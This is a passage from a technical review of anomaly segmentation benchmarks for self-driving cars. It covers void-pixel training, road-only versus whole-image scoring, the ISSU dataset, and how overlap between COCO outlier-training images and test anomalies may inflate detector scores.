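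The void classifier did better than the simple score on the two sets scored over the whole image, and worse on the two scored only on the road. The comparison is not quite fair, because the simple score came from a newer and more accurate segmentation network. When Blum and colleagues applied both methods to the same type of network, the void classifier raised AP from 1.8 to 10.3 on Fishyscapes LostAndFound and from 12.9 to 45.0 on Fishyscapes Static. Training on void also made the network less accurate on the known classes, lowering mean intersection over union, the average overlap between predicted and true areas, from 80.3 to 70.4 percent.

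On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the void classifier's main error was missing hazards. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, it found 11 of the 1,709 labelled components and produced 108 false ones, while the simple score found 134 and produced 602. One possible explanation is that bins, street lights and the backs of signs usually stand beside the road, so a network could learn to associate void with the roadside and not with the middle of a lane. Neither team tested this.

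The results for different kinds of anomaly in RoadAnomaly21 partly fit the idea that void mainly teaches a network to recognise objects similar to those labelled void. On images with unusual vehicles, the void classifier's AP was 12 points higher than the simple score's, and the ignored Cityscapes classes include caravans and trailers. On animals it was 7 points higher. On other objects, such as cones and tents, it was 3 points lower, although cones are probably common among the void pixels. This last group has only 11 images, so its result may be due to chance.

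How a method uses the void pixels also matters. Blum and colleagues trained a network to spread its probabilities evenly on void pixels instead of giving void its own output. This had little effect on segmentation accuracy, which stayed at 79.0 percent, but AP on Fishyscapes LostAndFound was only 1.7. Another method, Dirichlet DeepLab, learns how concentrated a distribution over the class probabilities should be, and it used void pixels as examples where that distribution should be flat. It reached an AP of 34.3 on the same images, the highest of the methods they tested, though its FPR95 was 47.4 percent and its training was often unstable. The void classifier's low scores therefore don't prove that void pixels are useless, but they do show that a network can learn to recognise Cityscapes void and still miss most of the objects on a road.

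### Void training since 2024

Sodano and colleagues use void pixels in a detector called Con2MAV. One part of the network computes a feature vector ℓ for each pixel and learns to make it long for known classes and short for void:

loss = max(1 − ‖ℓ‖², 0) for a pixel of a known class, and ‖ℓ‖² for a void pixel

To be flagged as an anomaly, a pixel must have a short vector and also differ from the typical features of its nearest known class. The second condition should reduce errors if the void examples are not varied enough. Sodano and colleagues write that their approach does not rely on unknown objects during training, yet they also call the void pixels "known-unknown examples". Both statements can be true only if void contains no unknown objects, but their own PANIC validation set labels bins and monuments, which are void in Cityscapes, as anomalies.

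STU's laser scans offer a cleaner test of void training, because Nekrasov and colleagues chose hazards that do not match the ignored objects in the training data. Their void classifier had an AP of 3.92, the second best of five methods. The largest-logit score reached 0.95, and an ensemble of three separately trained networks reached 5.17 without using void. All these scores are low partly because only a few dozen of about 100,000 points in a scan are anomalous. Void training seems to have helped somewhat even with unrelated objects, but the void classifier's FPR95 was still 78.6 percent, which is far too high for a car.

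Schmidt and colleagues argue that void is often not diverse enough to represent everything unknown, and that training on it leaks knowledge of the unknown categories into the model. To test their alternative, they removed the rarest fifth of the object classes from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, along with every training image that contained them. They then scored four methods from 0 to 100 on how well they found and outlined objects from the missing classes. The two methods that learn from void scored 7.4 and 8.4, and the two that do not scored 9.6 and 10.7.

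These margins are small, and the four methods differ in much more than their use of void. Schmidt and colleagues' detector performed best of the four, but it was also the best on the known classes, so its newer network may explain part of its lead. Isolating the effect of void pixels would require training the same network with and without them and testing it on objects absent from the void regions.

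## Objects off the road and the area that is scored

In the SegmentMeIfYouCan carriage scene, Chan and colleagues label the carriage and horses as anomalies but the parasols and chair behind them as void. None of the 19 Cityscapes classes includes any of these objects, so the class list cannot explain the difference. Chan and colleagues have in effect added a second criterion, relevance to driving, but their labelling policy gives only examples of it and no test for applying it.

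The criterion is reasonable because a driver has to react to the carriage but can ignore a café chair. It also means that annotators do not have to outline every parasol and flowerpot in the street.

An object's relevance depends on its location rather than its type. A chair that is harmless off the road would be a hazard in a traffic lane, and wind can blow a parasol into one. Annotators may also disagree about where the background begins, and the finished labels do not record how they decided.

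Some benchmark makers avoid judging relevance object by object by scoring only the road.

### Whole-image and road-only scoring

In Fishyscapes and RoadAnomaly21, almost the whole image is scored. Blum and colleagues pasted objects into Fishyscapes Static anywhere except on the recording car, so that every other pixel had a comparable chance of being anomalous. A detector therefore has to distinguish anomalies from buildings, trees and parked cars, whereas in LostAndFound and RoadObstacle21 it only has to distinguish them from the road surface.

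Blum and colleagues consider the second task too easy to properly test anomaly detection. They argue that hazards differ plainly from asphalt in texture, and that it is harder to give a hazard a higher anomaly score than the structures of a building. They therefore labelled the surroundings in the LostAndFound images.

Of the ten methods that Chan and colleagues tested on both versions of LostAndFound, nine had a higher AP when only the road was scored. Image resynthesis, which redraws the scene from its predicted labels, had an AP of 5.1 on the whole image and 57.1 on the road. Learned embedding density had 8.9 and 61.7. The two versions contain different selections of images, so the scored area may not explain the whole difference.

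Part of the increase is simple arithmetic. In the validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound, hazards cover 0.23 percent of the image area and scored known pixels 81.13 percent. Suppose a detector finds every hazard pixel and wrongly flags 1 percent of known pixels:

precision, whole image = 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.81) ≈ 22 percent

If only the road counts, and the road covers about 15 percent of the image, as in the original LostAndFound labels, the same detector does much better:

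precision, road only = 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.15) ≈ 60 percent

Chan and colleagues argue for scoring only the road, because that is where a missed object can cause an accident. A whole-image score gives a false alarm on a roof the same weight as one in the car's lane.

The results also show that scoring only the road does not always make the task easy. Learned embedding density had an AP of 61.7 on the LostAndFound roads but only 0.8 on RoadObstacle21. At the lowest overlap threshold, it produced 10,972 false components on RoadObstacle21, which has 388 real ones. The objection that asphalt makes the task too easy is therefore convincing for LostAndFound but much weaker for RoadObstacle21, which includes gravel, bricks and wet asphalt.

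Road-only scoring better suits a system that only has to keep its path clear. Whole-image scoring is more useful to someone who relies on the label map beyond the road, for example to predict what might enter the road.

### What road-only scoring requires

Road-only scoring needs an outline of the road, but in LostAndFound, Pinggera and colleagues annotated the free road surface only coarsely, though they annotated the obstacles finely. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, the annotated free space is bounded by a quadrilateral that starts at the logo on the recording car and doesn't follow the edge of the drivable area. The mask for the car itself is also misaligned. A detector gets a false positive for flagging any kerb inside the quadrilateral, and its mistakes on any part of a lane outside the quadrilateral aren't counted.

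*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), which introduced the method of filling in patches of road, restricts its LostAndFound evaluation to the annotated free space because the clutter beyond it has no labels. The paper does describe a test on that clutter as interesting.

Even a perfect outline of the road makes the test easier than driving, because people draw the road mask for the evaluation, whereas a car has to find the road itself. A detector that confuses the pavement with the road is not penalized, because the pavement is marked void and isn't scored.

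Objects at the edge of the road need their own rule. In RoadObstacle21, an object counts if the drivable area visually encloses it. This works for a small box with asphalt on all sides, but a tyre leaning against the kerb has road on only one side, and the road may enclose only the legs of a cow standing in the middle of a lane if the rest of it appears against trees. Chan and colleagues avoided such cases by choosing obstacles surrounded by road pixels. For other photographs, it would be more sensible to judge by where the object touches the ground.

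Road-only scoring also excludes a deer on the verge until it steps onto the road. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres per second, so an alarm just before the deer steps out could be the most useful one, but it earns no credit. This is true even of the Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences, 44 videos of moving hazards such as dogs and rolling balls, because their evaluation covers only the drivable area.

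### One dataset scored both ways

RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 differ in their objects and roads as well as in the area that is scored, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the scored area. ISSU scores the same images over both kinds of area, so only the area changes. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, by Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, introduced ISSU at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025.

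The images come from three existing collections of Indian road scenes: the India Driving Dataset, a companion set recorded in bad weather, and a set of dashcam videos. The static part has 3,436 training images, 762 validation images and 980 test images. The temporal test part has 1,140 labelled frames from 103 video clips. Its dashcam produces poorer images than the cameras used for the training data, so this part also tests how well detectors work when the sensor changes.

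The known classes are the 19 from Cityscapes, with two adjustments. Indian roads often have no clear edge, so drivable ground beside the road also counts as "road". Traffic cones and short traffic poles, which the India Driving Dataset includes under traffic signs, count as anomalies, as they do in other anomaly benchmarks.

An unknown object counts as an anomaly only if it is on the road or within 2 metres of it, a distance annotators judged by eye. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* adds that it must be likely to damage a vehicle or change its course. It must also be uncommon: auto-rickshaws and banners are void even on the road, because they appear so often. Typical anomalies are animals, water tanks, piles of sand, fruit from roadside stalls and deep potholes. Unknown objects that fail any of these conditions are void.

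A café chair 5 metres from the road would therefore be void in ISSU, as it is in the carriage image, but ISSU has a written rule for this. The 2-metre limit also includes a goat at the roadside, which RoadObstacle21 would ignore. The rarity condition depends on the country, so a rickshaw is an anomaly in RoadAnomaly21 but void in ISSU, although both datasets start from the Cityscapes classes.

Seven annotators worked on the labels for two months, after training until they matched the Cityscapes labels with 95 percent accuracy. Because they labelled all 19 known classes as well as the anomalies, Laskar and colleagues can change the scored area without relabelling anything:

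- Under the **anomaly protocol**, every pixel with a known or anomaly label counts.
- Under the **obstacle protocol**, only road and anomaly pixels count, and everything else becomes void.

The RoadObstacle21 rule treats a car or a pedestrian on the road as an obstacle, but the obstacle protocol does not. The protocol marks cars, pedestrians and motorcycles there as void, so a detector can flag them without a penalty.

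The anomaly pixels are the same under both protocols, so at any given threshold a detector has the same true positives. The obstacle protocol removes only known pixels, which can reduce false positives but not add any. Precision therefore cannot fall, and AP is at least as high under the obstacle protocol as under the anomaly protocol. How much higher it is depends on how many of the detector's false alarms lie off the road.

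The table shows AP on the static test images for detectors trained on Indian roads and on Cityscapes. The first three score individual pixels, while the other four score whole masks and were also trained on extra images of outliers.

| Detector | Anomaly protocol, trained on ISSU | Anomaly protocol, trained on Cityscapes | Obstacle protocol, trained on ISSU | Obstacle protocol, trained on Cityscapes |
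|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net | 4.2 | 3.6 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| DaCUP | 5.4 | 5.2 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| PixOOD | 20.3 | 11.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| RbA | 79.1 | 56.4 | 95.8 | 76.1 |
| EAM | 76.8 | 54.5 | 95.6 | 61.4 |
| UNO | 71.4 | 55.5 | 94.0 | 66.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 32.0 | 37.5 | 48.9 | 63.3 |

Laskar and colleagues tested eleven detectors trained on Cityscapes, counting versions with and without outlier training separately. JSR-Net, DaCUP and PixOOD have the three lowest APs on the whole image and the three highest on the road. They attribute the poor whole-image results to pixel-level methods lacking any notion of an object, which leads these methods to flag many scattered pixels with high confidence. Most of those pixels must lie off the road, since the problem almost disappears under the obstacle protocol.

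The reversal does not extend to component scores. Among detectors trained on Cityscapes, PixOOD has a component F1 of 28.0 under the obstacle protocol, and UNO has 38.5. PixOOD ranks pixels well, but UNO is better at marking objects as connected patches with few false patches.

Scoring only the road can raise or lower FPR95, because FPR95 is the share of known pixels wrongly flagged as anomalies, and the restriction changes which known pixels count. For PixOOD trained on Cityscapes, it falls from 73.7 percent on the whole image to 5.1 percent on the road. For a version of RbA trained on ISSU without outlier images, it rises from 73.4 to 77.5 percent. RbA gives some anomalies such low scores that, at the threshold needed to catch 95 percent of anomaly pixels, it also flags most of the image, including the road.

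Laskar and colleagues conclude that a change of domain, here from European to Indian streets, does less harm when only the road is scored, because roads look much the same everywhere. PixOOD's results support this. When it is trained on Cityscapes instead of Indian images, its AP falls by almost half on the whole image but by less than 1 point on the road. On the dashcam clips, the Cityscapes version scores slightly higher on the road than the version trained on Indian images, at 84.3 against 83.1.

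The conclusion is doubtful for mask-level methods. EAM loses 22 points on the whole image and 34 on the road, and UNO loses 16 and 28. RbA loses slightly less on the road, 20 points compared with 23 on the whole image. So scoring only the road reduces the loss from a change of domain for some detectors but not all, and a team that moves a mask-based detector to a new country cannot assume that it will.

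### Detectors that use the road

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 use the position of the road to avoid irrelevant alarms. In the simplest design, the detector multiplies each anomaly score by a road mask m, which is 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere:

new score = m · old score

If the mask is exact, the filter changes nothing under road-only scoring, because all scores on the road stay the same. When the whole image is scored, the filter removes every false alarm off the road, which can greatly improve the results if all the anomalies are on the road. But it also removes every correct detection off the road, and if more than 5 percent of the anomaly pixels lie outside the mask, FPR95 jumps to 100 percent.

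In *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a softer version of this filter. They multiply RbA's anomaly scores by the road mask from a segmentation network, then feed both the masked and the original scores to SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model that outlines objects. The original scores are important because a hazard that the network does not classify as road leaves a hole in the road mask, so multiplication alone could remove the hazard.

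Zheng and colleagues report an AP of 96.39 on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 91.54 for RbA alone, and 98.26 on RoadObstacle21, compared with 98.24. A filter that acts off the road would be expected to produce this pattern, although RbA's score on RoadObstacle21 left little room for improvement. These figures appear to come from the small public validation sets of 10 and 30 images. For the simple probability score on RoadAnomaly21, Zheng and colleagues list an AP of 40.40, whereas Chan and colleagues measured 28.0 on the test images.

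Their ablation, which adds and removes parts of the detector, suggests that knowing where the road is contributes little to the gain. On the older Road Anomaly set, most of the improvement comes from SAM and its fine-tuning. RbA alone has an AP of 85.42. Passing its unmasked scores to a fine-tuned SAM raises this to 92.31, and adding the masked scores brings it to only 92.41. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, the masked scores add about 2 points.

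*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* works in the opposite direction. Its detector draws a polygon around the predicted road and searches inside it for gaps in the road prediction. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If none fits well, the detector raises the gap's anomaly score to 0.99. It leaves scores elsewhere unchanged, so hazards on the road rank above false alarms, but the false alarms remain.

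The table compares its AP on public validation images with that of Maskomaly, the detector it builds on.

| Validation set | Where the anomalies are | Scored area | Maskomaly | With road polygon and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | mostly on the road | whole image | 17.20 | 67.41 |
| RoadObstacle21 | on the road | road only | 88.47 | 93.15 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | anywhere | whole image | 94.13 | 92.83 |

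The gain is largest when the hazards are on the road but the whole image is scored, because the position of the road then strongly indicates where the hazards are. Road position is less useful on RoadAnomaly21. The small loss on that dataset is weak evidence, since it comes from only 10 images.

Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, go furthest and look only for pixels that do not look like road. They prompt SAM 2, a newer version of SAM, with three points near the bottom of the image where the road should be, two points near the top where it should not, and a box around the lower 70 percent of the image. Each pixel's anomaly score is 1 minus SAM 2's confidence that it is road. The box matters most, raising AP on LostAndFound from 24.46 to 71.13.

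For the component scores, they also discard a suspicious patch if its estimated depth does not differ from that of the ring of road around it. This removes manhole covers and lane markings, but it can also remove flat debris. The predicted road mask tends to stop a few pixels short of the kerb, so they widen it by 10 pixels. This suppresses thin false alarms along the edge but may lose small obstacles there.

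Varghese and colleagues' detector has an AP of 51.3 on RoadObstacle21, against 30.7 for the best of the seven methods they compare it with. On RoadAnomaly21 its AP is 14.6, which is about what random scores would achieve. They attribute this to their deliberate focus on the road, since RoadAnomaly21 includes anomalies on pavements and in vegetation. Their formula is probably a second cause, because it gives a score near 1 to anything confidently classified as not road, including buildings and parked cars. The detector therefore cannot separate a cow from a house, but this does not affect its results when only the road is scored.

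Other detectors reduce false alarms without using the road. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) uses knowledge from a vision-language model to suppress alarms on trees and sky, which it identifies as a weakness of mask-based methods. *OoDDINO* (2025) first looks for anomalous objects, then selects pixels within them. Its AP rises from 83.4 to 87.3 on RoadAnomaly21 and from 85.9 to 94.1 on RoadObstacle21. The gain on RoadObstacle21 must come from separating hazards from the road surface better, because that benchmark never counted alarms off the road. A car also needs this separation when it has no hand-drawn road outline.

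## Checking outlier training images for overlap with the test anomalies

Many road anomaly detectors learn from extra images that stand in for anomalies, a technique called outlier exposure. If those images show the same kinds of object as the test set, a high test score may only mean that the detector recognises the kinds of object it learned to flag. The score is then weak evidence that the detector can find unfamiliar objects, even if the test labels are perfect.

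Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, named the technique and tested it on image and text classifiers. They kept the training outliers disjoint from the test outliers. For classifiers of small photographs, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images, and removed every picture that also appears in the CIFAR datasets used in their tests. For larger photographs, they used the version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes and removed the images that are in the standard 1,000-class version.

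At least for the small photographs, this rule excludes individual pictures but not whole kinds of object. A collection of 80 million web pictures presumably contains many pictures of dogs that are not in CIFAR. Road-scene detectors often meet the rule only in this weaker sense. Their training outliers and test images come from different datasets, but both can show cows.

### How outlier exposure works

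A typical recipe for road scenes has four steps:

1. Choose a source of outlier images, usually COCO and sometimes ADE20k.
2. Drop the images that show known classes such as people and cars.
3. Paste objects from the remaining images into street scenes, or mix whole outlier images into the training set.
4. Add a second loss that teaches the network to treat the outlier pixels as unknown.

*Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) gives the pasting step as a formula:

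new image = (1 − m) · street image + m · outlier image

The mask m is 1 on the pixels of the pasted object and 0 elsewhere. The same formula combines the two label maps, with an extra label for the outlier. This method can paste the object anywhere in the image, so a sofa may cover a parked car or appear in the sky.

Maximized entropy, a detector from *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* by Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, mixes in whole images instead. It starts from a network already trained on Cityscapes and retrains it briefly with a combined loss:

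L = (1 − λ) · mean(ℓ_in) + λ · mean(ℓ_out)

ℓ_in = −log p(y), for a Cityscapes pixel with label y

ℓ_out = −(1/19) Σ log p(k), for an outlier pixel, summed over the 19 known classes

The first part is the ordinary segmentation loss. The second part, the outlier loss, reaches its minimum of log 19, or about 2.94, when the network gives every class the same probability, 1/19. Suppose an outlier pixel shows a tiger and the network gives "person" a probability of 0.90, with the rest spread evenly over the other 18 classes. The outlier loss is then about 4.93. Its gradient for the logit of class k is p(k) − 1/19, which is about 0.85 for "person" and −0.05 for each of the other classes, so training lowers the "person" logit and raises the others.

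The anomaly score is the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p(k) log p(k), divided by log 19 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The tiger pixel starts with a score of 0.21, and a pixel with equal probabilities for all classes has a score of 1.

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk removed COCO images containing objects from Cityscapes classes and images less than 480 pixels high or wide, which left 46,751. For each of four training rounds, they randomly chose 297 of these and mixed them with all 2,975 Cityscapes training images, with λ set to 0.9. The network was therefore trained on at most 1,188 COCO images, less than 3 percent of the remaining images. AP on LostAndFound rose from 46 to 76 percent and FPR95 fell from 35 to 9 percent, while accuracy on the known classes dropped by only about 1 point.

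Later papers have continued to use this approach. *Neural Network Meta Classifier* (2024) uses the same 46,751 COCO images, the same 297 per round and the same λ. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues also took their outliers from COCO but blended the objects into Cityscapes images. Any overlap between COCO and the test sets therefore affects all of these detectors.

### Four kinds of overlap

| What overlaps | Example | Likely effect |
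|---|---|---|
| Outlier images and known classes | a pedestrian behind a COCO cow | more false alarms on pedestrians |
| Outlier categories and test anomalies | horses in COCO and in RoadAnomaly21 | test anomalies are easier to find than new objects |
| Image source or pasting method | objects cut from Pascal VOC for both training and testing | the detector can respond to familiar pictures or traces of editing |
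| Pretraining images and test anomalies | cows in the web photographs used for pretraining | the network already has useful features for cows |

The usual filter checks only for known classes, and it misses some of them. It relies on COCO's object labels, which cover 80 kinds of object but not sky, grass or buildings. A photograph of a cow in a meadow therefore passes the filter, even though "sky", "vegetation" and "terrain" are Cityscapes classes. If the outlier loss covers the whole photograph, it also trains the network to make uncertain predictions for meadows. Applying the loss only to the cow's pixels avoids this.

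Cityscapes classes in the outlier training images usually make the detector worse, so developers have good reason to look for them. Categories that the outlier images share with the test anomalies are easier to overlook because they tend to improve the score.

Shared sources matter most for Fishyscapes Static, whose anomalies are objects pasted from Pascal VOC. Blum and colleagues kept Pascal VOC out of their own training. They also used a separate small set of Pascal objects for the public validation images, so that developers could not use the validation images to learn how the hidden test images were made. Training a detector on pasted COCO objects avoids the test cut-outs, but the detector may still learn to treat hard edges and mismatched lighting as signs of an anomaly.

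Results on a companion set, Fishyscapes Web, suggest that the pasting method can matter a lot. Blum and colleagues planned to renew this set every three months with objects from recent web images. For the June 2019 edition, they made the pasting more realistic by adding motion blur, depth blur and glow. The AP of their best embedding-density detector fell from 78.9 in the March edition to 41.9 in June, while that of the simple probability score barely changed, from 17.7 to 17.8. The objects changed as well, but Blum and colleagues attribute the fall to the detector's sensitivity to visual appearance. This detector had not trained on pasted objects, so the way a benchmark maker edits images can affect even a method without outlier exposure.

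### COCO's categories and the test anomalies

Ten of COCO's 80 categories are animals: bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. The table compares COCO's categories with anomalies from four test sets.

| Anomaly | Test set | Matching COCO category |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa, television monitor | Fishyscapes Static | one for each |
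| Horse | RoadAnomaly21 | horse |
| Tractor | RoadAnomaly21 | none; truck is closest |
| Rickshaw, carriage, jet ski | RoadAnomaly21 | none |
| Traffic cone, tent | RoadAnomaly21 | none |
| Stuffed toy | RoadObstacle21 | teddy bear, for some |
| Sleigh, tree stump | RoadObstacle21 | none |
| Dog, ball | LostAndFound | dog, sports ball |
| Crate, pallet, tyre, bumper | LostAndFound | none |

A detector trained on all of COCO's non-Cityscapes categories has learned to flag every kind of object in Fishyscapes Static, though from different pictures.

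RoadAnomaly21 overlaps only partly with COCO, but animals appear in two thirds of its images. COCO has categories for the most common farm animals but not for deer, goats, donkeys or camels. A detector trained to flag cows and horses will probably detect a deer more easily than a tent, so a list of exact matches understates the overlap.

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk write that their network saw none of the test objects during outlier training, because the training and test datasets are disjoint. They acknowledge that some of the outliers are "known unknowns", giving the example of dogs in the test data that look somewhat like cats in COCO. But COCO has dogs too, and a filter that removes only Cityscapes classes would keep them, so the overlap is closer than their example suggests.

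### Scores by kind of anomaly

If shared categories inflate the scores, a detector trained on COCO should do best on animals. In 2021, Chan and colleagues reported average precision (AP) on RoadAnomaly21 separately for images with only animals, only vehicles or only other objects.

| Detector | Outlier data | Animals (59 images) | Vehicles (23 images) | Other objects (11 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
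| Maximized entropy | COCO | 92.2 | 79.0 | 51.6 |
| SynBoost | yes | 54.7 | 57.8 | 43.1 |
| Image resynthesis | none | 51.4 | 57.8 | 40.4 |
| Learned embedding density | none | 43.9 | 30.3 | 24.2 |
| Simple probability score | none | 25.2 | 30.2 | 26.1 |

At first sight, the results fit this prediction well. Maximized entropy leads image resynthesis by 41 points on animals, the group that COCO covers best, by 21 on vehicles, and by 11 on other objects (cones and tents), which COCO does not cover. SynBoost, an extension of image resynthesis that the benchmark also marks as using outlier data, has no such advantage on animals.

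Image resynthesis is a poor control, however, because it uses an older and less accurate segmentation network. The simple probability score uses the same network as maximized entropy, but without the retraining. Maximized entropy beats it by 67, 49 and 26 points, in the same order. Part of these gains doesn't come from training on outliers, because the two detectors also compute their scores differently. On LostAndFound, switching from the largest probability to entropy raised the original network's AP from 27 to 46 before any training on COCO images.

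Learned embedding density uses no outlier data, but its AP scores put the groups in the same order. Its AP on animals is 1.8 times its AP on other objects, the same ratio as for maximized entropy. Animals may simply be easier for some methods to detect.

The component scores further weaken the overlap explanation. Maximized entropy has a component F1 of 41.9 on animals, 25.4 on other objects and 16.2 on vehicles, so its lowest score is on vehicles rather than on the group that includes cones and tents. Image resynthesis has the same order, with scores of 16.4, 12.9 and 6.1. Both detectors score more than two and a half times as high on animals as on vehicles, although only maximized entropy was trained on COCO images.

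AP also depends on how much of the image the anomalies cover, which seems to differ between the groups. A detector with random scores has an AP equal to the share of scored pixels that are anomalous. Chan and colleagues tested an ensemble of networks that performed close to randomly, with an AP of 18.8 on vehicles and 10.4 on other objects. This suggests that the other objects cover only slightly more than half as much of the scored area as the vehicles.

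When Maximized entropy catches 95 percent of the anomaly pixels, it wrongly flags 17.8 percent of known pixels in the vehicle group and 18.3 percent in the group of other objects (FPR95). If the ensemble's AP values are taken as rough shares of anomaly pixels, its precision at that threshold would be about 55 percent on vehicles and 38 percent on other objects. Much of the drop in AP from 79.0 to 51.6 may therefore come from the smaller share of anomaly pixels.

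The advantage on animals remains in FPR95, which is 7.2 percent on animals and 17.8 percent on vehicles. But learned embedding density also has a lower FPR95 on animals (63.2 percent) than on vehicles (88.4 percent). Object size could explain some of the difference. The anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 range from 122 to 883,319 pixels, and Chan and colleagues found that detectors generally outline large ones better. They do not give sizes by category, so it is unclear whether the animals are larger.

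The group of other objects also has only 11 images, so missing one large tent could lower its AP considerably. The category scores are consistent with COCO's animals having an effect, but they do not show that the effect exists or how large it is.

### The same detector with and without outlier data

Comparing two versions of one detector avoids most of the differences between methods. RbA, short for "rejected by all", works with a network that predicts masks. For each pixel, it adds up the support q(k) that all masks together give to each known class k, then computes:

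score = −Σ tanh(q(k)), summed over the known classes

A pixel that one mask confidently assigns to "road" has a score of about −0.76. A pixel that has little support from any known class has a score near 0, and a higher score means the pixel is more anomalous. The version with outlier exposure also trains the network to give outlier pixels little support for any known class.

The 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues includes both versions on RoadObstacle21.

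| RbA version | AP | FPR95 (%) | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With outlier data | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 |
| Without outlier data | 87.9 | 3.33 | 50.4 |

RbA reaches an AP of 87.9 without outlier images, so most of its AP does not depend on them. Adding them changes the false positive rate much more, reducing it to about one fortieth. Outlier training seems to help mainly with the hazard pixels that RbA would otherwise score lowest, and these matter most for safety. The survey does not break the results down by object, so it is unclear whether the gain is larger for stuffed toys than for tree stumps.

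Shoeb and colleagues also trained a simple segmentation network on general image features that the model DINOv2 had learned from a very large collection of unlabelled photographs. They measured AP with the entropy score before and after adding COCO outliers.

| Test set | Entropy score, no outlier data | Maximized entropy, COCO outliers |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 42.7 | 81.5 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 36.9 | 85.4 |

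Outlier training accounts for about half of the final AP here, far more than for RbA. (The survey lists the same AP on RoadObstacle21, 42.73, for the largest-logit score, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.) The gain is larger on LostAndFound-NoKnown, even though COCO has no category for most of the hazards named in the table above, so shared categories cannot fully explain it.

Results by hazard group in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification* support this. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk divided the LostAndFound objects into people, standard objects such as crates, "emotional" hazards such as dogs and balls, and random hazards such as tyres and pallets. At an entropy threshold of 0.7, outlier training reduced missed objects from 1,511 to 879, with fewer misses in all four groups. False detections rose from 10 to 135, so part of the improvement came from flagging more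 of everything. Still, the network became better at finding crates and tyres after training on photographs chosen for quite different objects.

### Which leading detectors use outlier data

In the survey's standings from March 2025, the six detectors with the highest AP on RoadObstacle21 all used outlier data, and PixOOD, which does not, came seventh. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, PixOOD came first, and four of the top six detectors used no outlier data. The table shows AP for a selection of detectors.

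| Detector | Outlier data | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | yes | 95.1 | 79.3 |
| UEM | yes | 94.4 | 81.0 |
| Mask2Anomaly | yes | 93.2 | not listed |
| UNO | yes | 93.2 | not listed |
| EAM | yes | 92.9 | not listed |
| LR | yes | 92.0 | 83.7 |
| PixOOD | no | 88.9 | 85.1 |
| RbA | no | 87.9 | not listed |
| DaCUP | no | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| FlowEneDet | no | 73.7 | 79.8 |
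| PEBAL | yes | 5.0 | not listed |

PEBAL's score shows that training on outlier data does not guarantee a good result. The two rankings are not directly comparable because several of the leaders on RoadObstacle21 are missing from the other list. SegmentMeIfYouCan updates its online leaderboard over time, so any cited rank should include the date.

PixOOD's first place is good evidence that a detector can do without outlier exposure, but its lead is narrow. The DINOv2 network that Shoeb and colleagues trained with COCO outliers, which was not part of the main ranking, had a slightly higher AP than PixOOD (85.4 against 85.1) and a much higher component F1 (58.8 against 44.4).

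PixOOD also takes its features from DINOv2, which was pretrained on a large collection of web photographs that almost certainly includes dogs, balls and tyres. A detector described as using "no outlier data" may therefore still depend on pretraining images that show the same kinds of objects as the test anomalies. Detectors trained with outlier data have the same problem, since UEM can use DINOv2 features and LR uses SAM. Shoeb and colleagues report that UEM modelled unknown objects better with DINOv2 features than with features from two other kinds of pretraining. The choice of pretraining can therefore affect the score even when the outlier images stay the same.

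Overlap between the test anomalies and the pretraining images leaks less about the test than overlap with the outlier exposure images. Pretraining on a million unlabeled images of dogs may give a network distinctive features for dogs, but only the outlier exposure loss explicitly trains it to flag them as anomalies. Either kind of overlap rules out the claim that the detector found an object absent from its training data.

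Researchers usually disclose outlier exposure more clearly than pretraining. In their results tables, Chan and colleagues mark detectors that need outlier data. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, from July 2026, still does so and also marks detectors that retrain the segmentation model or an extra network. But a yes-or-no mark does not identify the outlier categories, so readers cannot tell whether a detector was trained on animals or furniture.

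### Experiments that change the outlier images

The clearest way to measure overlap is to change the outliers and keep everything else the same. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk did something close to this when they replaced COCO with the void regions of Cityscapes. AP on LostAndFound was 46 for the original network, 76 after training on COCO and 17 after training on void. The network retrained on void also became less certain about many known pixels. They tuned the loss weight and the number of training rounds separately for void, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

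*Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) likewise reports that COCO is a better stand-in for anomalies than the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes. Its comparison with the void classifier is less direct, because that detector also uses a different training loss.

These experiments cannot show whether COCO's advantage comes from its variety or from its overlap with the test objects. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of outlier classes, but for classifying small images rather than for road scenes. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and took outliers from the 100 other classes in CIFAR-100. The average AP rose from 78.5 with 10 outlier classes to 85.1 with 30 and 85.3 with 50, and adding more classes barely helped.

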